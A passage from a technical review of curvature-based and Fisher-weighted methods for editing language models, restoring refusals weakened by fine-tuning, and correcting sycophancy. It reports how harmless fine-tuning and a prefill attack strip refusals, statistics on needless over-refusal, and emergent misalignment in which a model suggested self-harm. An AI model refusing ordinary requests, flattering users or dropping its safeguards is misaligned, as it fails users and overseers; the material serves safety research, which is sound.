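The repair trains the model on contexts unrelated to the removed facts, towards a mixture of its current probabilities and the original model's. It uses no curvature. The program accepts a round of repair only if every fact still meets its target and the measured KL divergence from the original model has fallen.

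Chen and colleagues tested what each part contributes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The WMDP column averages the biology and cyber scores.

| Version | WMDP (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60.0 | 68.4 |
| Edit only | 29.2 | 57.9 |
| Repair procedure only | 34.3 | 60.3 |
| Edit, then repair without the forgetting targets | 44.6 | 64.8 |
| Edit, then repair | 29.0 | 63.8 |

The K-FAC-guided edit removed the knowledge but lowered the MMLU score by 10.5 points. The repair restored 5.9 of those points and left the knowledge as well hidden as before, so more than half of the measured damage was unnecessary. The repair took 3.7 minutes, compared with 31.8 minutes for the edit. A similar repair is probably worth trying after any curvature-constrained correction.

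The repair has to keep suppressing the target behaviour. Without the forgetting targets, about half of the lost dangerous knowledge came back, even though the repair contexts were unrelated to it. For a habit such as sycophancy, the equivalent risk is that training the corrected model to match the original on harmless conversations would bring some of the habit back.

Running the repair procedure alone did worse on both measures, so the edit is a useful starting point. Because this comparison removes the whole edit, it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from K-FAC. The evidence for recomputing the curvature after the attention edit is clearer. When the program changed the feed-forward matrices using curvature computed before that edit, the finished model scored 32.1% on WMDP and 61.8% on MMLU, both worse than with recomputed curvature.

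The repaired model still lost 4.6 points on MMLU, whereas K-FADE lost only 1.2 on Zephyr. I wouldn't read much into this gap, because the setups differ and RMU's results differ even more, with a loss of 0.9 points in McKinney and colleagues' test and about 15 in Chen and colleagues'. The more recent test was either much harder on every method or less favourable to the methods competing with its own. The strength of the edit also matters a great deal. Raising the limit on how much forgetting each instalment could require from 0.05 to 1 lowered WMDP accuracy from 40.7% to 25.9% and MMLU from 66.8% to 58.8%.

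On the invented-authors benchmark, PTP-U answered 74% of questions about real authors correctly. A method that uses prompt instructions instead of changing weights scored 75%, so PTP-U showed little sign of damaging this knowledge. But this test left out questions about the invented authors that the model was supposed to remember, which is the knowledge K-FADE damaged most.

### Restoring refusals

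Refusals are more like habits than facts are, since a model has to recognise dangerous requests on any subject. In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026) tried to restore refusals that ordinary fine-tuning had weakened. They fine-tuned three chat models with rank-32 adapters on Dolly, a set of 15,000 harmless instructions and responses. Each model then complied with more than a fifth of the 382 dangerous test requests.

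The correction raises the loss on 50 harmful examples and divides the gradient by the curvature of the fine-tuning task, much as K-FADE does. The preservation set is a sample of the Dolly data. The curvature is estimated with L-BFGS rather than a Fisher matrix. L-BFGS takes small trial steps and records how the gradient changes. The table gives the results before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning, and after the correction. A lower task loss is better.

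| Model | Stage | Harmful responses (%) | Task loss | GSM8K (%) | TruthfulQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 1.4 | 1.9 | 75.2 | 45.5 |
| | Fine-tuned | 25.5 | 1.2 | 72.4 | 39.0 |
| | Corrected | 3.0 | 1.3 | 76.5 | 43.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 0.0 | 3.6 | 76.4 | 56.3 |
| | Fine-tuned | 24.7 | 1.2 | 60.2 | 44.5 |
| | Corrected | 1.5 | 1.4 | 75.1 | 53.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | Original | 0.0 | 2.5 | 20.1 | 37.2 |
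| | Fine-tuned | 21.4 | 1.1 | 19.6 | 32.3 |
| | Corrected | 0.0 | 1.3 | 22.1 | 36.8 |

Most refusals returned, and the models kept most of what they had learned from Dolly. They also regained other abilities that fine-tuning had harmed. SaLoRA, the best method without curvature, keeps new training away from the features that support safety. It left harmful response rates of 8.1%, 3.4% and 0% on the three models. The gap between SaLoRA and the curvature-based method is convincing only on Llama-3.1, since the gap on Qwen comes to about seven requests.

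Curvature probably accounts for less of this success than the method's name suggests. Bach and colleagues build the curvature estimate from ten recorded steps, which can describe at most 20 directions, while adapters of this size on Llama-3.1-8B have about 13.6 million weights. The method treats the curvature as uniform in every other direction. Each update also shrinks the adapter's weights slightly towards zero, and setting them all to zero would give back the original, safe model. Partly undoing the fine-tuning in this way could restore refusals by itself, and would explain why the mathematics and TruthfulQA scores moved back towards their original values.

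Bach and colleagues compared their method with plain gradient ascent, which left harmful responses at 24.5% even though it raised the loss on harmful text much more than their method did. But their formula for gradient ascent has no shrinking step, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations. They could settle the question by multiplying the fine-tuned adapter by 0.9, then 0.8, and so on, and measuring refusals and task loss each time.

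The method also limited task damage only loosely. Bach and colleagues aimed to keep the loss on preserved examples from rising by more than 0.1, but on held-out Dolly examples it rose by about 0.2 for Qwen and Llama-2. They didn't measure needless refusals, which a correction of this kind could easily increase.

They explain the result by arguing that fine-tuning moves safety behaviour aside without erasing it. As evidence, they show that the original and fine-tuned models' losses on individual harmful examples are highly correlated, at 0.85 to 0.99, while the correlations for other kinds of text vary widely. I don't think we can infer much about refusals from this correlation, because it was 0.995 in Llama-3.1 even though that model's harmful responses had risen from 1.4% to 25.5%. The quick recovery using 50 examples is better evidence that the ability to refuse had survived.

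The restored refusals were also weaker than the original ones, although the recovery would have looked almost complete in a test with plain requests. When an attacker supplied the first four tokens of a compliant answer, the corrected Llama-3.1 gave a harmful response 63.0% of the time, compared with 78.4% for the fine-tuned model and 47.4% for the original.

### How much of this applies to habits?

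Success rates for removing knowledge are weak evidence about correcting habits, because a method can pass those tests just by damaging the model's answers on a subject. The side effects are better evidence. K-FADE's constraint protected distant behaviour well but neighbouring behaviour badly, even when the preservation set included the neighbouring behaviour. When correcting sycophancy, the behaviour to change and the behaviour to keep are about as close as they can be. I therefore expect a constrained correction to leave arithmetic and general conversation almost untouched, but to make the model less likely to agree with true claims and accept good evidence.

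Bach and colleagues' results are closer to the running example, but their models had safe behaviour to recover, which fine-tuning had only recently weakened. A model that has flattered users since its earliest chat training has no such behaviour to recover. The comparison is better when the habit appears late, as when sycophancy rose during one stage of training OLMo 3. A developer could then treat the model from before that stage as the safe original and try to restore the way it answered mistaken users.

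Bach and colleagues warn that their approach may fail when two objectives depend heavily on the same parameters, because a small constrained update may be unable to improve one without harming the other. The overlap Shapira and colleagues found, a third of the weights they identified for sycophancy, suggests that sycophancy is at least partly such a case. The other two thirds lie outside the overlap, so a correction might still work by changing those.

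PTP-U's design could carry over to sycophancy fairly directly. Its targets compare the same answer after two matched questions. For sycophancy, the pair would be a question with a user's mistaken claim and the same question without it, and the target would limit how much the claim raises the probability of the wrong answer. The repair contexts would have to include users who are right and users who bring good evidence. General text alone would not specifically restore the behaviour most at risk, which is responding appropriately to these users.

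Ma and colleagues' over-correction experiment would be a good test of the constraint because it has a known side effect to prevent. On true-or-false claims, their adapters made Llama-3.1-8B less sycophantic but also much less likely to use a reference note. A researcher could repeat the training with a K-FAC constraint and compare the models trained with and without it at the same reduction in sycophancy. If a preservation set of general text prevented most of the drop in note use, the constraint would be protecting a useful behaviour that nobody had to specify in advance.

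If the constraint worked only after the researcher had added examples of proper updating, it would need to be compared with training on those examples alone. It could add little for the 8-billion-parameter model, because the examples nearly removed the problem without any constraint. They still left a large loss in the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, and a constraint that reduced that loss would be the first good reason to prefer this approach for sycophancy.

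## Does a correction survive when the model is trained further?

Ordinary fine-tuning can undo a correction quickly, even when the new training data is harmless. In one experiment described below, fine-tuning on 100 everyday instructions raised a model's rate of harmful responses from 0% to about 60%. A Fisher-weighted penalty slows this loss, but in the most direct comparison it preserved refusals much less effectively than replay. One likely reason is that the weights a behaviour depends on change during training, so a Fisher matrix computed at the start goes out of date.

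### Turning the penalty round

The preservation set leaves out the old habit during a correction, but should also include the new behaviour once the correction is finished. Suppose a developer has taught a model to dispute false claims, and a customer then wants to fine-tune it on sales conversations. To protect the correction with EWC, the developer collects examples of the corrected behaviour, computes the diagonal Fisher matrix on them at the corrected weights, and adds the usual penalty to the customer's training loss, treating the correction as the old task.

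For sycophancy, the examples should include both true claims that the model accepts and false claims that it disputes, so that the penalty protects both behaviors.

The Fisher matrix describes the behaviour in the examples used to compute it, so the choice of data matters. *AlignGuard-LoRA* (Das, Borah and colleagues, 2025) uses a Fisher penalty to protect safety while training adapters, but its formula computes the matrix from the loss on the new task. In their experiments, updates along the matrix's sharpest directions reduced refusals. Even so, such a matrix mainly identifies the weights that the new task needs, and penalising changes to them could slow learning without protecting all safety behaviour.

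### EWC compared with replay

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) computed the penalty on safety data and compared it with other continual-learning methods. They first trained LLaMA2-7B on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that looked harmful. They then fine-tuned it with rank-8 adapters on school mathematics, film-review sentiment or Python code.

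The strongest method overall was Dark Experience Replay (DER). It stores some safety prompts together with the safe model's logits. During later training, it penalises the squared difference between the stored logits and the current ones. The comparison also included:

- A-GEM, which recomputes the gradient on stored safety examples during training and removes any part of the update that opposes it.
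- Learning without Forgetting (LwF), a form of distillation that keeps the model's last hidden states on the new data close to those of the safe model.
- MagMax, which merges models after training by keeping, for each weight, the larger of the changes made in the two stages.

The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that received a harmful response, averaged over three test sets, and the score on the new skill.

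| Method | Maths: harmful | Maths: skill | Sentiment: harmful | Sentiment: skill | Code: harmful | Code: skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 66.0 | 24.8 | 6.2 | 95.4 | 46.4 | 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8 | 23.8 | 1.6 | 92.2 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| DER | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.7 | 94.4 | 0.5 | 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 22.6 | 1.6 | 95.4 | 0.4 | 20.7 |
| LwF | 2.7 | 20.4 | 2.1 | 94.5 | 4.3 | 18.9 |
| MagMax | 16.0 | 22.8 | 2.2 | 90.4 | 9.3 | 14.6 |

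EWC reduced harmful responses on every task, but after mathematics training the model still complied with almost half of the harmful requests. A larger λ might have reduced compliance further, since EWC had lowered the model's mathematical skill by only one point. On code, no value of λ looks likely to match DER, because EWC's penalty was already strong enough to remove more than half of the coding skill, and the model still gave harmful responses 17 times as often as with DER.

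DER's advantage probably comes partly from giving more weight than EWC to changes in confident answers. Suppose later training lowers the log-odds of two refusals by 1 each, and the model initially refuses one request with probability 0.999 and the other with probability 0.5. Even with an exact Fisher matrix, EWC's penalty weights the first change about 250 times less than the second. DER weights them equally because it compares logits directly. It also measures the actual change in outputs, so it doesn't need the quadratic approximation.

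Alssum and colleagues tested three model families, but they included EWC only in the LLaMA2 comparison with harmless data. They tested DER and LwF in more settings. After mathematics training, the harmful response rate with DER was 7.1% on Mistral-7B and 4.0% on Gemma-2B, compared with 83.7% and 78.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. DER also needed few stored examples. When a tenth of the LLaMA2 training data was harmful, 50 examples kept the rate at 3.5% and 250 kept it at 2.3%.

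The DER models also refused harmless requests more often, which these figures don't measure. In the tests with some harmful training data, they refused 9% to 16% of harmless requests, compared with about 1% for ordinary fine-tuning and 1% to 3% for LwF. DER copies the safe model's outputs, so it may have preserved needless refusals that the safe model already made.

### How harmless training could reach sensitive weights

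Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that training on mathematics can affect refusals even if it starts out at right angles to the few directions in weight space that refusals depend on, because it can later curve into them. A random update would barely touch those directions, since a model has billions of weights.

Let g be the gradient of the new task's loss at the corrected weights and H the matrix of its second derivatives. If training follows the gradient in very small steps, then after time t (the learning rate times the number of steps) the weights have moved by

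Δ = −t g + (t²/2) H g + O(t³).

The first term is the initial direction of training. The second appears because the gradient changes as the weights move. Their argument needs three conditions:

1. Safety depends mainly on a few directions with high curvature, the leading eigenvectors of the safety Fisher matrix.
2. The initial gradient g has almost no component along those directions.
3. The vector Hg does have a component along them.

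Movement along the sensitive directions then grows with t², where t is training time. Damage grows with the square of that movement, so it grows with t⁴. Doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16, which would look like a sudden collapse after a period of little damage.

A two-weight example shows how further training can begin to affect refusals. Refusals depend only on θ₁, which has a Fisher entry of 100, and the new task has the loss −θ₂ − 0.1θ₁θ₂. At (0, 0), the gradient points entirely along θ₂, so the first step doesn't change refusals. But as θ₂ grows, increasing θ₁ also lowers the loss. After time t, θ₂ is about t and θ₁ is about 0.05t², which gives an estimated KL on refusals of 0.125t⁴, or 0.008 at t = 0.5 and 0.125 at t = 1.

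For the general theorem, Springer and colleagues also assume that the original model gives exactly the ideal probabilities on safety prompts, though they show that a weaker condition is enough. They further assume smooth losses and plain gradient descent on the new task's loss alone.

The proof of the fourth-power law also has a gap. It subtracts an error term that can grow as t³ from a lower bound that grows as t⁴. For small t, the error term can be larger (at t = 0.1, t³ is ten times t⁴), and then the bound guarantees nothing. For large t, the expansion stops being accurate. The example shows that the mechanism is real, but the proof doesn't establish that damage in a language model must follow this law.

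The experiments test other parts of the theory. Springer and colleagues compressed the gradients from 100 safe responses to 4,096 dimensions, computed the Fisher matrix for each block of weights, and found that a few eigenvalues dominated. This supports the first condition, although a Fisher matrix computed from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues in any model.

They then fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B on seven datasets and calculated ΔᵀFΔ for each finished update. When they trained all the weights, this score was higher for bad medical and financial advice than for ordinary data. It did not detect 100 ordinary-looking instructions that another team had selected for their ability to break safety, although training on them raised LLaMA's harmfulness from 1.11 to 3.70 on a five-point scale. When they trained low-rank adapters instead, the score had no clear relation to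 harmfulness.

The adapter results also count against the claim that degradation is inevitable. LLaMA's harmfulness was 1.10 after adapter training on either dialogue summaries or mathematics, practically the same as before.

### Does the argument defeat a constant penalty?

The theorem applies to training with no protection after the first step. EWC changes the training path because its penalty pulls θ₁ back whenever it moves. In the two-weight example, a penalty with λ = 1 holds θ₁ to about 0.001 at t = 1, compared with 0.05 without it. The estimated KL falls from 0.125 to 0.00005 and grows roughly with t² instead of t⁴.

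Springer and colleagues criticize projections that developers don't update during training. But a fixed projection still prevents the drift in their theorem if developers apply it at every step. With plain gradient descent, removing the θ₁ component of each gradient keeps θ₁ at exactly zero, no matter how strongly the loss curves. Adam could bring some of that component back, as it can with CrispEdit. The theorem therefore applies only to a check or projection that stops after the start of training.

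Fixed protection has a different weakness because the sensitive directions can rotate. In a modified version of the example, refusals depend on θ₁ + 0.05θ₂² and the new task's loss is −θ₂. At the original weights, θ₂ has no first-order effect on refusals, so its Fisher entry is zero and neither EWC nor a fixed projection restrains it. At t = 1, the damage is as large as in the first example.

| Protection, computed once | Estimated KL at t = 1 if the path bends | Estimated KL at t = 1 if the sensitive direction rotates |
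|---|---|---|
| None | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| EWC penalty, λ = 1 | 0.00005 | 0.125 |
| Projection at every step | 0 | 0.125 |

Low-rank adapters can have this problem from the first step. Training normally starts with B at zero, so the product BA is zero whatever A contains, and every Fisher entry for A is zero. Once B changes, A affects the model's output, but a Fisher matrix computed on the fresh adapter leaves the A matrices, half of the total, unprotected.

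Springer and colleagues consider rotation only to show that it needn't cancel the damage they have already derived. They don't prove that it harms a model under a fixed constraint. How much rotation matters in practice depends on how fast a real model's Fisher matrix changes.

### How sharpness changes during harmless training

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured such changes directly in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They further trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to refuse harmful requests, using 10,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals, which reduced harmful responses to 0% on their test. They then trained all the weights on 100 examples from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and harmful responses rose to 59.6% for Llama and 67.5% for Qwen.

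The safety training had lowered the highest curvature about a hundredfold in most layers. After further training on the 100 harmless examples, this curvature continued to fall in the middle layers but rose 11.2-fold in one feed-forward matrix of the last layer. For comparison, the researchers trained a separate copy of the model on science questions and measured the curvature for that skill. The same harmless training raised that curvature only 1.2-fold in the same matrix, and accuracy on science questions fell much less than refusals did.

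Part of this pattern may come from how it was measured. Guo and colleagues used the empirical Fisher with refusals as the labels, and its values grow whenever the model becomes less confident in refusing. In the agree-or-dispute model, a fall in the probability of the labelled answer from 0.999 to 0.9967 is enough to raise these values 11-fold. But confidence alone wouldn't explain why the middle layers moved in the opposite direction, so the change in the last layer probably has another cause as well.

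Either way, the result is a problem for EWC, because a developer who computes the penalty just after a successful correction is measuring the Fisher entries when they are smallest. With the same λ, the penalty would be about a hundred times weaker than one computed before the safety training. Sampling labels from the model would only partly fix this.

Guo and colleagues argue that training on harmless data leaves the model able to recognise harmful requests but disrupts the last step, which turns recognition into refusal. As part of their evidence, they copied the last layer's activation from the safe model into the damaged one, which restored 96.9% of the gap between refusal and compliance scores. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model computes its next token from that activation alone, so the copy would restore most of the gap wherever the damage had occurred.

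The speed of recovery is better evidence, and it clearly shows that the knowledge behind the refusals survived. After training on 100 harmless examples, 10 safety examples were enough to bring harmful responses back to 0%, and after 5,000 harmless examples, 50 were enough. Starting the damaged Llama's answers with an apology reduced harmful responses from 59.6% to 2.1% without any training.

Adapters slowed the damage but did not stop it. Llama's harmful response rate was 11.0% after 100 examples and 31.2% after 5,000. Choosing harmless examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful training helped only a little. The rate was 54.6%, compared with 63.4% for random examples in the same test, so avoiding an obvious conflict at the start of training is evidently not enough to prevent the damage.

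### Constraining activations as well as weights

If the weights that matter keep changing, a developer could constrain the model's activations instead of its weights. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) does this for guard models, which screen requests before they reach another model. The method finds 32 directions in each chosen layer's activations that help separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. It then penalises movement along those directions, with a separate penalty strength for each.

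They call these weights Fisher information, but the formula averages squared activations along each direction, not squared gradients. The weights therefore measure the size of the activations, not how strongly the output responds to them. A direction with small activations could strongly affect the model's decision and still get little protection. Activation covariance has the same limitation, and it did much worse than K-FAC in Ikram and colleagues' LeNet-5 test.

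Training Granite Guardian, a guard model from IBM, on 2,000 harmless examples reduced its refusals from 85% to 0%. With the penalty, refusals fell only to 75%. Each rate is based on 20 prompts, so 75% means 15 refusals. The model trained without the penalty also gave no clear answer to any prompt, and the measured distance between its activations for harmful and harmless prompts was exactly zero. These two results suggest a general breakdown or a numerical fault more than a specific loss of safety.

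A larger test on WildGuard is more convincing. Its attack success rate rose from 9.2% to 17.1% with ordinary fine-tuning and fell to 3.6% with the penalty. These results support constraining activations, but they don't show that the weighting helps, because there was no matching run with all directions weighted equally.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, constrain weights and activations together. A layer with weights W and input h computes Wh, followed by a simple nonlinear function. To first order, Wh changes by

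W₀Δh + ΔWh₀.

Peng and colleagues conclude that restricting either ΔW or Δh alone is not sufficient. If ΔW is restricted in one layer, earlier layers can still change that layer's input. Changes in W can also affect prompts outside the sample of harmful prompts on which Δh is restricted.

The argument is right about constraints on individual layers, but it doesn't show that weight constraints must fail. On a fixed prompt, activations change only if weights somewhere in the model change. A full Fisher matrix over all the weights would count both effects. The diagonal and K-FAC approximations would miss part of them because they ignore interactions between layers.

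A method called CWAC projects updates to feed-forward matrices away from the inputs those matrices receive on harmful prompts, much as AlphaEdit does for facts. It also penalises changes in safety-related features, which a separate network called a sparse autoencoder extracts from the activations. On Llama-3-8B, the average harmful response rate over three tasks was 66.0% with ordinary fine-tuning, 17.6% with the best competing method and 9.8% with CWAC. Accuracy on the new tasks stayed at about 87%.

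Each constraint worked fairly well by itself, but the combination gave the fewest harmful responses on all four models. The activation penalty may compensate for a limitation of the projection, which CWAC computes only once, before training. As earlier layers change, later ones receive inputs that the projection wasn't designed for. The protection weakened with larger updates. In a test of learning rates, the share of harmful responses under CWAC rose from 35% at the lowest rate to 68% at 0.0001.

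### Recomputing the Fisher matrix

The direct remedy for an outdated matrix is to recompute it. In the rotation example, updating the projection at every small step would let θ₂ grow while lowering θ₁ just enough to keep refusals unchanged.

In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) recomputed the matrix less often. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law and code in turn. After each subject, they computed an empirical Fisher matrix for the current model on 500 safety examples, merged the new sensitive directions with the old ones, and projected later gradients away from both. The table gives average performance on the three subjects and a safety score that combines refusals, truthfulness and lack of bias.

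| Method | Safety | New subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 91.4 | 38.2 |
| Ordinary adapters | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| EWC | 52.1 | 59.4 |
| 10% safety data mixed in | 64.8 | 60.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 |

The EWC baseline also recomputed its Fisher matrix for each subject, so recomputation doesn't guarantee success. If that matrix came from the previous subject's data, it would have protected medical and legal skills more than refusals. SafeAnchor's result doesn't show how much recomputation helps, because the method also penalises KL divergence from the previous model on safety prompts and replays safety examples when refusals fall too far, which happened after 3 of the 15 training rounds.

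The extra computation was moderate. Each recomputation took about 12 minutes, for a total of 37 minutes across three subjects in a run of nearly eight hours. The projection made each training step about 18% slower. With 500 safety examples and 5,000 training examples seen three times, one recomputation adds about 3% to the number of examples processed. Recomputing every 50 steps, at SafeAnchor's batch size of 16, would add about 60%. A developer could reduce this to 12% by using 100 safety examples, but the estimate would be noisier.

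A penalty that uses a recomputed Fisher matrix should still be centred on the corrected weights. If refusals have already fallen from 99.9% to 50%, centring it on the current weights would preserve the damaged behaviour. However, when the recomputed matrix is used with a penalty centred on the corrected weights, the formula only roughly approximates KL. In the refusal example, its estimate is about nine times the true value, whereas the original matrix gives 1/29 of the true value. The overestimate is the safer error for protecting refusals.

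EWC's original appeal was that a developer could discard the old data, and recomputation removes much of that advantage. A developer who keeps safety examples for recomputation can also replay them, and DER did this with excellent results using as few as 50 of them. A-GEM recomputes only a gradient, not curvature. It kept harmful responses below 2% when the training data was harmless, but the rate was 7% to 17% when a tenth of the data was harmful.

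A fixed Fisher penalty still makes sense when the safety data is confidential or otherwise unavailable during later training. When the data is available, a recomputed penalty is justified only if it beats DER with the same computing time, the same safety examples and equal performance on the new task.

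## Which side effects does the constraint miss, and what catches them?

A Fisher-weighted constraint misses side effects on behaviour that is rare in or absent from the preservation set. Such behaviour includes recalling uncommon facts, answering harmless requests that look dangerous, and agreeing with users who are right. Mixing well-chosen examples of good behaviour into training has worked better overall than penalties, but somebody must first find out which behaviour is at risk.

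### How little a rare behaviour counts

The Fisher matrix is an average over the preservation set, so each behaviour counts in proportion to its share of the prompts. In the model that agrees with true claims with probability 0.9, the log-odds of agreeing is a weight with a Fisher entry of 0.09. Suppose no other behaviour depends on that weight, and the developer limits the estimated average KL to 0.02. The table shows how far the constraint lets agreement fall.

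| Share of preserved prompts with a true claim | Fisher entry | Lowest permitted probability of agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.045 | 78% |
| 10% | 0.009 | 52% |
| 1% | 0.0009 | 1.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.00009 | practically 0 |
| None | 0 | no limit |

Measuring the true KL would not catch the side effect in the 0.1% case, because the average would be about 0.017, still within the limit. General web text probably contains few conversations in which a user makes a checkable claim, so a preservation set drawn from it would leave this behaviour near the bottom of the table. The developer can raise the behaviour's share of the preservation set or give it a separate limit, but only after thinking of it.

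### What low-curvature directions hold

One experiment shows what a model may keep in the low-curvature directions that CrispEdit lets training change. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) deleted the weights along these directions in the open model OLMo-2-7B. They estimated K-FAC factors from about 20 million tokens of text. In three of the later layers, they kept the directions that accounted for 60% of the curvature in two feed-forward matrices and set the rest to zero.

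The edit was meant to remove memorised text, and it mostly did. Given the start of each memorised passage, the original model completed 99.9% of the passages word for word, and the edited model completed 3.4%. For historical quotations, the rate fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. The table shows some effects on other abilities, as percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions (logic) | 76.4 | 81.2 |
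| TriviaQA, with a source text supplied | 76.0 | 72.0 |
| TriviaQA, from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 |
| PopQA (lesser-known entities), from memory | 80.7 | 59.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 67.5 | 44.7 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 |

The edit preserved logic and the ability to answer from a supplied text, but it harmed factual recall and arithmetic. Merullo and colleagues summarise the mathematics results as 66% to 74% of the original performance, but their detailed figures for multi-step arithmetic are worse, at 40%. In one problem, the edited model wrote out every step correctly but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. General damage to the model can't explain the loss, because a rival method, which learns from examples of memorised text which weights to switch off, left the model with slightly higher perplexity but a GSM8K score of 61.0.

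Rare facts suffered most. Accuracy on the names of companies' chief executives fell by 78%, while accuracy on countries' largest cities barely changed.

The pattern arises because curvature is averaged over texts. Suppose a fact has its own weight direction, with a curvature of 10 on the one text in 1,000 that uses the fact and 0 on the rest. The direction's average curvature is then 0.01. Another direction with a curvature of 0.1 on every text has an average ten times higher, although the fact's direction is a hundred times more sensitive on the texts that use it. Merullo and colleagues add that low-curvature directions may also hold precise mechanisms for calculation, which need not be memorised.

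Deleting these directions is much harsher than a correction, which only moves the weights some way along them. CrispEdit made 3,000 factual edits to LLaMA-3-8B without lowering its GSM8K score, although it did badly on facts close to the edits. So a correction need not damage rare abilities, but the constraint does little to protect them. A developer who tests only common knowledge and logic after a correction is testing the abilities that the constraint protects best.

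### Needless refusals

Safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces this to harmless wording in harmful training prompts, which the model learns to associate with refusal. According to *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026), most models tend strongly to over-refuse after such training.

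Rates of needless refusal vary widely between models. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open models on OR-Bench, which contains harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. The models refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of them. A model's rate of needless refusal had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how often it complied with harmful requests. For example, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.80% of the harmless requests and gave unsafe answers to 0.16% of the harmful ones, while Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% and gave unsafe answers to 0.30%. Evidently, a model can be safe without refusing many harmless requests. The audit compares finished models, though, so it doesn't measure how many refusals any particular round of training added.

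Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3-8B refused only 2.80% of harmless prompts derived from Wikipedia, a quarter of its rate on OR-Bench. A preservation set of similar text would contain few of the requests most at risk of being wrongly refused.

In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) compared the gradients of different prompts during the safety training of Llama-2-7B-Chat. Gradients from plainly harmless prompts had little in common with those from harmful ones. Gradients from harmless prompts that look risky were much more similar to those from harmful prompts, especially when the researchers paired the risky-looking prompts with refusals. Learning to refuse harmful requests therefore tends to push the model towards refusing risky-looking ones too. A Fisher matrix computed on plainly harmless prompts would probably give little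 weight to the directions that cause this.

Chen, Hao and colleagues train on borderline requests paired with helpful answers, and remove the main refusal directions from those examples' gradients. They report up to a 14% relative improvement in needless refusal over the next-best method. However, this projection doesn't alter the gradients from harmful prompts, so it doesn't remove the push they identified as the cause of needless refusal.

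When a developer corrects sycophancy, the borderline prompts are those in which the user is right. Adding these to the preservation set is far more useful than adding another thousand Wikipedia passages.

### When a narrow change spreads

Emergent misalignment is harder to anticipate because the damage appears on topics unrelated to the training data. Mushtaq and colleagues produced it by training a model to stop refusing requests in narrow domains, but it more often follows training on harmful examples. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that learned to write insecure code and then suggested self-harm in reply to an everyday lifestyle question.

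A general change may be easier to learn than a narrow one. According to Kaczér and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues found that it takes a smaller change to a model's weights to make it misaligned in general than in only one domain, and that the general solution is more stable.

Suppose a model has two weights: θ_g, which changes behaviour everywhere, and θ_n, which changes it only in the target domain. Training succeeds when 2θ_g + θ_n = 1. Under a uniform penalty on weight movement, the lowest-penalty solution is θ_g = 0.4 and θ_n = 0.2, so the general weight supplies 80% of the effect. If the preservation set contains prompts on which θ_g does harm, and the Fisher entry for θ_g is 100 times that for θ_n, the general weight's share falls below 4%. If the set contains no such prompts and the two entries are equal, the share stays at 80%. Fisher weighting can give the narrow solution a lower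 penalty than the general one, but only when the preservation set covers the places where the change would spread.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a narrow solution in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* by changing the learning-rate schedule while they trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice. No run had clearly better behaviour on unrelated questions at an equal or lower training loss. Some of the defences described below did find narrow solutions, but adjusting the schedule doesn't seem to be enough.

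Researchers still disagree about the cause, which *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) calls an open question. The paper also cites work in which the measured rate changed substantially when different judges scored the same answers. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* reports that misalignment appears more readily on prompts that share an underlying functional structure with the training prompts. This could help with choosing preservation examples, and for sycophancy it suggests using prompts in which a user asserts something and asks for confirmation, whatever the subject.

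### Do good corrections spread too?

Some spread is desirable because a correction should also apply to false claims on other subjects. There is little evidence that good behaviour spreads as readily as bad behaviour.

Kaczér and colleagues trained control models on good examples in four fields: code, law, medicine and security. On unrelated questions, these models gave misaligned answers at most 1.3% of the time. The original model's rate was only 0.08%, which left no room to detect an improvement. But incoherent answers rose from 1.1% to between 5.5% and 10.7% after training in every field except medicine, so harmless narrow training can evidently disturb unrelated behaviour too.

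*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first seemed to find that good behaviour spread very fast, since a few good examples erased the misalignment almost immediately. Most of the effect turned out to come from differences in response length. Once the lengths were equalised, models could still be moved back and forth between good and bad behaviour, but a handful of examples was no longer enough.

If general rules are easier to learn than specific ones, whether they are good or bad, a model corrected for sycophancy may learn to disagree with everyone, because that is simpler than checking each claim. A weight constraint can't separate helpful generalization from harmful generalization, because both change the model's behavior outside the correction set. Developers can separate them by using examples in which the user is right.

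### Penalising the outputs directly

A developer can compare the models' outputs directly instead of estimating how weight changes will affect them. At each training step, the program runs the original and current models on the same prompts and adds λ times their KL divergence to the loss. For very small weight changes Δ, the KL divergence approximately equals ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the full Fisher matrix, but it stays accurate when the changes are large.

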